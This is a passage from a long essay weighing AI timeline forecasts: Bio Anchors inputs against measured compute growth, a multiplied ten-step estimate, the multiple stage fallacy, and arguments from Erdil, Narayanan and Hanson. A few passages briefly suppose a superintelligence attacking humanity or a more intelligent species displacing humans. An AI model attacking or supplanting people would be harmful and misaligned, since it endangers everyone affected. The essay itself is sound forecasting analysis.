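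*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, looked at five groups of experts and found that they all had "different weaknesses". It concluded that their forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

### Must you meet your peers halfway?

Ord's first argument relies on a disputed claim in philosophy, that you should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as your own. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you are and as good at judging the evidence. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Elga, who also argued against ranges of probabilities, defends the general claim, which is called the equal weight view.

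On the rival, steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your answer. Thomas Kelly argued that if one friend did the sum correctly, the other's mistake is no reason for the first to change answers. Always splitting the difference would also make the evidence irrelevant once both people had announced their opinions. The usual reply is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure, so neither can follow the advice "stick to your answer if you reasoned well."

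Forecasting TAI is unlike splitting a bill, where the friends see the same figures and have a long record of getting such sums right. Nobody has a record of predicting when TAI arrives, and people at AI companies see evidence that others don't. Elga accepts that equal weight often doesn't apply in messy disputes. For example, two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither has independent grounds for treating the other as a peer. Demski and Tsvi were in a similar position, since they also disagreed about related questions such as AI's creativity.

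This gives committed experts on both sides an excuse to keep their forecasts, but it doesn't help a reader who has no settled view on those related questions. Ord addresses his advice to "most of us", and it is good advice for such readers, though they still have to decide which experts to average.

### How far does the argument get?

The earlier formula for a humbler forecast includes a fallback, which is the probability to use if your own model is worthless. In Ord's argument, the fallback is what other informed people think. The table shows the resulting forecasts for a sceptic whose own model gives TAI no chance of arriving within about ten years. The sceptic gives someone else's forecast a weight of either 10%, which is close to steadfast, or 50%, as the equal weight view requires. The table ignores the differences between the milestones.

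| Whose forecast the sceptic mixes in | With 10% weight | With 50% weight |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts (about 15%) | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Ord (about 40%) | 4% | 20% |
| Kokotajlo (76%) | 7.6% | 38% |

If "too likely to ignore" means 1%, the sceptic reaches that threshold in every case, so the modest conclusion doesn't depend on which reasonable panel is chosen or on who is right about peer disagreement. If it means 10%, the sceptic reaches it only by using equal weights and choosing Ord or Kokotajlo over the panel, so the conclusion depends on those choices.

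A critic could object that this makes the modest conclusion too easy to reach. There have always been people certain that TAI will arrive next year, and giving one of them a tenth of the weight would add ten percentage points to the mixture. The mixture therefore needs a rule for whom to include, and that rule can't come from disagreement alone. The objection is weaker now than it would have been twenty years ago, because a reader can leave out every well-known proponent of short timelines and still get about 15% from LEAP's experts.

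None of the combinations in the table makes TAI likely within ten years. To reach the strong conclusion, a reader has to put most of the weight on people who already accept it. For example, someone who mixes Kokotajlo's forecast with the panel's would have to give Kokotajlo more than 57% of the weight to get above even odds, and disagreement among experts is no reason to do that. All these forecasts predate METR's November report on Anthropic, and a new poll might well produce higher numbers. But if most experts came to expect TAI within a decade, their agreement would support the strong conclusion, whereas Ord's argument starts from their disagreement.

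## Which way have the assumptions erred since 2020?

Most inputs to the models of the early 2020s turned out to be too slow, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had a hidden lean towards early dates. *Bio Anchors* is the easiest to check, because Cotra wrote down a growth rate for each input that determines when developers can afford the compute for TAI.

In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten compared those rates with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened. The comparison comes from John Crox, who in 2025 published a report card on a model that Davidson had built in 2023. That model adds to Cotra's framework the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. (It is separate from Davidson's 2021 model of repeated attempts.)

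| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Estimated actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and cheaper chips together | 1.8-fold (1.4 × 1.3) | 2.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | No growth | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

The review's text gives 3.6-fold a year as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. This is probably a slip for 2.4-fold, since 3.6 is also the review's figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's forecast supports the lower number. Her median requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute. At 2.4-fold a year, compute reaches that level after 32 years, in 2052, which is her median date. At 3.6-fold, it would have reached it in about 2042.

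The slip matters because the review attributes most of the shortfall to algorithms. If Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth, her figure for algorithms would account for 77% of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. With 2.4-fold growth, it accounts for 55%. The rest comes about equally from longer training runs, which Cotra left out, and from faster growth in spending and chip performance per dollar.

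### One input was too fast

Cotra's assumption of 1.4-fold growth in spending applies to the years after 2025. She expected spending to rise much faster before then, reaching $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025. That figure was probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model of that year, cost $490 million to train, though a company may have spent more on a model it never released.

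A dollar also bought more than Cotra expected. At her 2020 prices and rate of improvement, $1 billion would have paid for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Developers usually get between a third and a half of that speed, so the run used roughly 3 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was therefore very good, partly because two errors cancelled out. According to the review, nearly all of her shortfall up to that year came from algorithms.

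Her rates for the years after 2025 already look too slow. She expected physical compute to grow 1.8-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. This growth gives no sign of a slowdown, though data centre capacity is a different measure from the size of a training run.

Lengthening training runs will probably stop helping sooner. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, effective compute would grow 7.7-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

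### Why the figure for algorithms was so low

Cotra relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which implies a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has built, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

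These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment explains only about a third of the error. Even the unadjusted 1.7-fold is far below 3-fold, because the study measured progress on a task that had become easy. Over five years, 3-fold growth a year produces a total 65 times larger than 1.3-fold growth does.

The 3-fold estimate is also uncertain, and some of the gain may come from better data. But Cotra's figure would have been too fast only if algorithms had improved by less than 30% a year.

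### Outsiders were further off

Sceptics might expect people outside the AI safety community to have chosen better inputs. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a comparison. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets the superforecasters' median answers beside Cotra's:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
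| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(The 2.5 years for spending is an average that includes slower growth late in the century.)

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for the largest run was about twice the $490 million cost of Grok 4. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was a fourteenth of Grok 4's cost, and at their rate of growth the largest run would not cost $490 million until about 2056. They made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, but two years after Cotra made hers. Both underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. The superforecasters came closer, though their question was only about image recognition.

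With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Their estimate of spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input, and it is also the one they got most wrong. Knowing less about AI didn't protect them from bias, or at least it didn't make their estimates more accurate.

The same tournament asked about results that AI systems might achieve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

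| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models would have missed all four, so the outcomes are far from independent and the real ratio is much smaller.

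These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and at least thirty times as much carbon to be captured from the air as actually was. The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risk. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's forecast of a catastrophe, and probably their forecast of TAI as well.

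### The last eighteen months

More recent forecasters had seen ChatGPT and had a fast trend to extrapolate, but most still underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts by several groups, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. His forecasts for both tests had been more optimistic than most.

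The largest error was in mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks.

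Some forecasts expected faster progress than has occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. So the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about what AI can do. Someone who defines TAI by its effect on the economy has much less reason to move their date earlier.

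### Where the date of 2030 comes from

According to Astral Codex Ten, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model moves its AGI forecast from 2043 to 2030. Crox's calculation starts from 2040, and the new growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034.

The rest comes from a second change, which lowers the compute needed for full automation. Davidson's model assumes that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolated from there. This cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and Crox reaches 2030 by averaging over faster and slower scenarios.

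The growth rates are measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox says is hard to base on data. In the slow scenario, current models can do 1% of the tasks, full automation is eight orders of magnitude away, and growth slows sharply, so full automation arrives around 2035. In the fast scenario, current models can do 10% of the tasks and AI automates all of them by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

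*Bio Anchors* can be corrected in a similar way without changing its estimate of the requirement. If growth from 2020 continues at 10.7-fold a year, it will cover Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude in just under twelve years, which moves her median from 2052 to about 2032.

### What growth rates cannot test

Cotra's and Davidson's inputs are evidence against the suspicion that their models' assumptions about spending, prices or algorithms favoured early dates. Several of the inputs erred towards later dates, which also fits the opposite charge, that caution at a large funder made the dates too late. But a single underestimate of the AI boom could explain most of those errors.

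None of this tests how much compute TAI needs. Someone who thinks it needs 10^31 FLOP and someone who thinks it needs 10^37 would have predicted the same data centres and algorithmic gains. Correcting the growth rates therefore doesn't remove a lean towards early dates that might be hidden in the compute requirement, or in the assumption that compute will be enough.

Faster growth reduces the error in a forecast date that comes from misjudging the requirement. At 2.4-fold growth a year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays TAI by 2.7 years, but at 10.7-fold the delay is about one year. A forecaster who sets the requirement five orders of magnitude too low is then wrong by five years instead of thirteen, as long as the fast growth lasts.

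Later events also can't justify a forecast that was unjustified when it was made. Anyone who guessed in 2020 that algorithms would improve 3-fold a year was right, but would have needed an argument for that guess, because the only direct study at the time had found 1.7-fold. Cotra did give an argument for her figure, although it turned out to be wrong.

### Was *Bio Anchors* vindicated?

Astral Codex Ten argues that *Bio Anchors* got the hard parts right. Compute drove progress, algorithms improved in a way that forecasters could measure, and correcting one or two inputs produces a date that many people now find plausible. On this view, the method is still sound, and the report's failure is a reason to check inputs more carefully.

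Critics reply that the forecast was wrong and that Yudkowsky, who rejected the method and expected AGI sooner, was right. They also dispute the claim that no new paradigm has appeared, pointing to models that reason for longer before they answer. Others doubt that this counts, because the extra reasoning soon becomes expensive. The review treats longer reasoning as a real change, but one too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

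Both sides are judging Cotra's forecast before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives in 2052, her median will have been exactly right even though its inputs were badly wrong.

The more serious objection is that a method can come close to the truth because its errors cancel. Multiplying several rough guesses works well if each is off by a small factor. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, typically give a result that is off by less than a factor of five. The method fails if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the question, and critics think the amount of computation done by nematodes is such a guess. One critic imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% after averaging in the Second Coming at one end and gifts from aliens at the other. Even if growth turned out to be close to 2.5%, that would be little reason to trust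 the economist's method.

The review's defence is that they do cancel, and that keeping only the middle anchor, a brain-sized model with a medium horizon, barely changes the estimates. This is because Cotra put a total of 35% on the three anchors below the middle one, and a total of 35% on the two above it and the possibility that all six were too low. The median therefore falls near the middle anchor, whether or not the others make sense.

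That defence works only for the median. At Cotra's rates, developers could afford about 4 × 10^29 FLOP by 2031, five orders of magnitude short of the middle anchor. Most of her 10% chance of TAI by then must therefore come from the lower anchors. The argument from broad uncertainty depends on near-term probabilities like this one, so it also depends on the lower anchors.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the review, found another problem, and Alexander asked readers in *Open Thread 422* whether everyone had missed it. To judge how far AI fell short of the brain's efficiency, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons have little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But her model uses the answer as its estimate for 2020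 and counts improvements in algorithms from that year.

Moving the starting year by twenty years in either direction changes the remaining distance by 2.3 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, and by 9.5 at the 3-fold rate. The larger change is most of the distance between GPT-3 and her median requirement. Correcting her rate of algorithmic progress therefore makes the model much more sensitive to the starting year, for which she had little evidence.

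## Do forecasts of long timelines hide assumptions of the same kind?

A forecast that TAI is far away also needs a milestone, a unit and a view about what limits progress, so the same four questions apply, except that the last becomes whether the assumption pushes the date later.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from 10% to 45%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the probability at 0.4%. Neither author dismisses AI, and one works at OpenAI. They listed ten things that must happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

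The last two columns below show the result when each step's probability is raised by ten percentage points (up to 100%) and when each step's chance of failure is halved.

| Step | Original | Ten points higher | Half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| AGI costs under $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% | 26% | 58% |
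| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 56% | 73% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 100% | 97.5% |
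| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.3%** | **12%** |

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each step makes the result almost six times as high. Raising the result above 10% takes much larger changes, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say, but fairly small ones are enough to overturn their estimate of "less than 1%".

The milestone has a larger effect. The contest organizers defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean systems already in large-scale use by 2043. Self-driving vehicles that ended driving jobs wouldn't be enough, nor would warehouses with almost no human staff. But the organizers also said that their real interest was the threat from advanced AI. A superintelligence that needed to attack humanity only once could be expensive and have no robots of its own.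 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this, but assume that the judges were worried about AI doing ordinary work in bulk.

If the other probabilities stay the same, dropping the robot requirement raises the result from 0.4% to 0.7%. Dropping the $25 limit as well raises it to 4.2%, and also dropping the required growth in chips and power raises it to 9%. Most of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' lowest figure therefore comes from the demanding milestone. The paper states this milestone openly, so the assumption is hidden only when somebody quotes "less than 1%" without it.

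The 16% for cost also depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computation, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, whereas Carlsmith's range ends at 10^17. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expect it to gain at most two within 15 years. That rate of improvement is close to Cotra's, so the disagreement is mainly about the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much, but Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 falls just below that range.

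When a reader asked for a confidence interval around the 0.4%, Sanders replied that a probability already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty. This is true of uncertainty about the ten steps, but the calculation leaves out the chance that they are the wrong steps. Suppose the probability would be 10%, the judges' lowest figure, if the framework were worthless. The overall probability then stays below 1% only if the framework has less than about a 6% chance of being worthless.

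### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has long warned against this way of forecasting. The page *Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains his objection with an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

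Yudkowsky sees several errors in forecasts like this. People don't raise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. They forget that there may be a way around a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

An example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 3%. But suppose progress in AI is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30%. Success at the first step is evidence that progress is fast, so the probability of the second should rise to 82%, and the probability of each later step should rise to about 90%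 if all the steps before it have succeeded.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. This goes too far, because multiplying probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Jeff Kaufman makes this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replying to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman points out that people often multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and this works fairly well. But a business can measure those rates, and nobody can measure the equivalent for AGI. Kaufman also agrees that it is very hard to imagine a surprising success and then update far enough on it.

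Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low result, but argue that they chose general steps and properly estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones. For example, they give chip production a much better chance of growing massively in a world on course for AGI than they otherwise would. They also give that world a higher risk of war and regulation.

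Critics objected that the estimated risk of war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan makes most advanced chips today, they said, but it would matter less if other countries had built many more factories. One of the pair accepted that their estimate might be tied too closely to present conditions. But removing the risk of war altogether raises the result only to 0.6%.

A more damaging objection is that the list includes five events that could delay AGI but none that could bring it back on schedule. One critic suggested three: an international race, a boom in investment, and an expensive early AGI that makes the missing breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the estimate rises to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it is about 3%. The reply accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The omission fails all four tests: it was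 unstated and unjustified, it made the forecast date later, and the "less than 1%" estimate depended on it.

People who expect AI soon can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to it. Five independent routes with a 15% chance each give a 56% chance that at least one works. But if all five need the same missing idea, that chance can't be higher than the chance that somebody finds the idea.

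There is little reason to suspect Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of choosing their inputs to get the answer they wanted. The result surprised them, and they say they had been wrong until recently. They also expect much more progress later in the century. Sanders guessed a 3% chance of transformative AGI for 2053, and the two give it a 41% chance by 2100.

### How quickly will growth slow down?

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) is more moderate. In April 2025, Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about 20 years and gave this a 30% chance of happening within ten. That chance is well above the 10% version of the modest conclusion, so Erdil's case is an argument only against the strong conclusion.

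Erdil starts from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Workers worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do remotely, and Erdil assumes that AI would have automated those jobs by the time Nvidia's annual revenue reached that amount. That would take about eight years if the revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, but centuries if it grew by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chooses a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

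To see how much that choice matters, treat the eight years as eight doublings, the first of which takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| 10% | 12 years |
| 20% | 20 years |
| 30% | 38 years |
| 50% (the same number of dollars each year) | 255 years |

Erdil writes that any slowdown at all would be enough for a multi-decade forecast, but in this simple version a 10% fall adds only four years. The 30% has much the same role as the 10% by which the original *AI 2027* model shortened each successive doubling of the time horizon. Erdil has better evidence for the direction than the *AI 2027* forecasters, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. But one industry can't show how large the slowdown will be for AI.

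Erdil also expects AI to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. If chip prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, it will have about 10^26 FLOP per second in 20 years, roughly ten times as much as all human brains together. That is a high threshold for automating remote work, because only some people do it. If one person in ten works remotely, 10^26 FLOP per second is about a hundred times what those people's brains use.

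This kind of reasoning can also give early dates. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites Kurzweil, who compared computers with the brain in 1999 and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Kurzweil was asking when computers could match a person, while Erdil asks when there will be enough computers to do most of the world's remote work.

### Erdil's bottlenecks

Revenue growth might instead speed up if AI took over its own development. Erdil doubts this will happen before AI has automated much of the economy. A researcher's job involves more than writing code and interpreting clean results, and experiments need compute and data as well as ideas. Many software improvements work only in very large models, so researchers can't find them without large experiments.

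Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong". If they fail, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that software alone will produce explosive progress. Yet he gives only about a 10% chance that algorithms will improve ten times as fast, without much extra compute, for at least a few months in the next decade. Unless he expects a long delay for some other reason, that implies roughly an 80% chance that the bottlenecks hold, which is a lot of confidence to place in arguments he considers weak.

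There is some evidence for the assumptions behind long timelines. In 2025 AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip (or its equivalent), and that figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable. Total revenue had grown because companies were running more chips. This fits Erdil's view that compute limits AI's economic effects, though competition may also have kept prices down. He also observes that AI's speed advantage shrinks as tasks become harder. It is billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research.

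The evidence on messy work is less clear. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to test AI on such work by having it manage simulated vending machines and a real café and shop. The host still counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions about AGI.

METR's report on Anthropic is evidence against Erdil's view. If AI has nearly doubled the company's rate of progress, it has done so well before automating much of the economy. But Anthropic's compute was also growing fast, so the report doesn't show how far AI could speed up research without more compute.

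Erdil's own forecast has become earlier. In November 2026 he debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil also put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's figure is twice the 10% he gave in 2025 and covers a much shorter period, though the two events aren't the same. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between them wasn't huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

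Even these dates depend on which milestone is being forecast. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports an earlier median from Erdil of 2055 to 2060 for the year when US economic growth passes 5%. A sceptic who quotes that as a forecast of AGI makes AGI seem further away than Erdil thinks it is.

### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, will set the pace, because after a capable system is invented, businesses still have to find uses for it and reorganise their work around it.

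Slow adoption is a reasonable assumption for hospitals and factories but a much weaker one for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel changed this view partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics. If Patel is right, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy won't hold back AI research.

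Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He states this exception explicitly, but a forecast also needs a probability for it. Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% has to allow at least a 20% chance that the framework will stop applying before 2029. The slow spread of past technologies is little evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

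Narayanan also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This could be true even if self-improvement succeeds, because employers would still need time to change. That is a good reason to expect a delay between AGI and mass unemployment, but not to expect AGI itself to come late.

### Centuries at the present rate

Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report, reached a much later date by asking AI researchers about past progress. In the early 2010s he described informal conversations with people who had each worked in one subfield for about twenty years. They typically thought their subfield had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in that time, and few had noticed any acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

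The method's advantage is that specialists know more about their subfield's history than about its future. But it assumes that progress will continue at the same rate, and that "5% of the way" means something definite. If a subfield is at 5% and the figure doubles every ten years, it reaches 100% in 43 years instead of the nearly four centuries that a constant rate implies. As Todd found with benchmarks, low scores can hide a lot of progress. The method also treats subfields separately, so it would miss a general technique that improved many of them at once, as deep learning soon did.

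### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Some people expect no change soon without extrapolating anything. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls their reasoning the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He writes that people argued this way about AI timelines for years. They felt free to assume that AGI was decades away because nobody knew when it would come.

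A sceptic might reply that new inventions hardly ever cause disasters, so anyone who predicts one has to make the case. Alexander answers with two conflicting base rates. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Each side can choose the comparison it likes, which Alexander says the rationalist community calls "reference class tennis". Forecasts of dates have the same problem, because forecasters might compare AI's progress with that of the internet or electricity, or extrapolate from AI's own recent growth.

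Alexander's alternative is no better for choosing a date. He holds that someone totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% chance, and that any other number needs a specific argument. Like the argument of Yudkowsky's character Humbali, this rule gives a 50% chance whatever the deadline. It is useful for challenging people who present a very low number as mere caution, but not for finding a better number.

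### Does "no change soon" deserve a head start?

Forecasts of long timelines have one advantage over forecasts of early dates. Few decades bring anything like an industrial revolution, so a sceptic can fairly start from a low probability, such as the 2.6% that comes from counting calendar years.

But "no change" can mean that the world stays as it is or that a trend continues, and in AI these conflict. Effective compute has been growing more than tenfold a year. If that growth continues, AI systems will probably change a great deal. Someone who expects them to stay much as they are has to predict that the growth will stop or that it will no longer matter. The low starting probability of TAI doesn't also make a slowdown likely. A sceptic needs evidence for that, such as the limits on spending and energy or Erdil's example of the internet.

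### Do unequal costs justify unequal standards?

Being unprepared for TAI could be far worse than preparing too early, so some people want more evidence for a long timeline than for a short one. This higher standard makes sense when making decisions, but not when estimating probabilities.

A safety programme that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million is worth funding if the risk is above 10%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% might report 15% to be on the safe side. The funder would then spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. The $100 million already reflects how bad the outcome would be, so raising the probability counts the severity twice. A sceptic who lowers a probability to prevent panic makes the same mistake in reverse. Expecting AI too soon also does harm. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention people who neglect saving or having children because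 they think transformative AGI is imminent.

Unequal costs do justify checking some numbers more carefully than others. Suppose the loss would follow from transformative AGI by 2043, and the programme cost only $500,000. It would then be worth buying at any risk above 0.5%. At an estimate of 0.4%, the funder should refuse. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each step raises the estimate to 2.3%, and the programme would then be worth more than four times its price. A very low estimate therefore needs close checking when someone uses it to reject a cheap precaution.

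### Who states their assumptions more openly?

Neither side is clearly more explicit than the other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published every probability, with a calculator for readers who disagree, much as Davidson and the AI Futures Project did. Erdil gave probabilities for the outcomes he thought unlikely and said which of his own arguments were weak. But Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", and Alexander complained that this could mean anything from 1% to 33%. Amodei's prediction of an early date, 2026 or 2027, is also loosely worded and hard to check.

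The two sides differ more in how soon their forecasts can be proved wrong. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so that prediction can soon be tested. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, Erdil's median will still look reasonable, even if the bottlenecks he described had little to do with the delay. Sceptics can make up for this by also making shorter-term predictions. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
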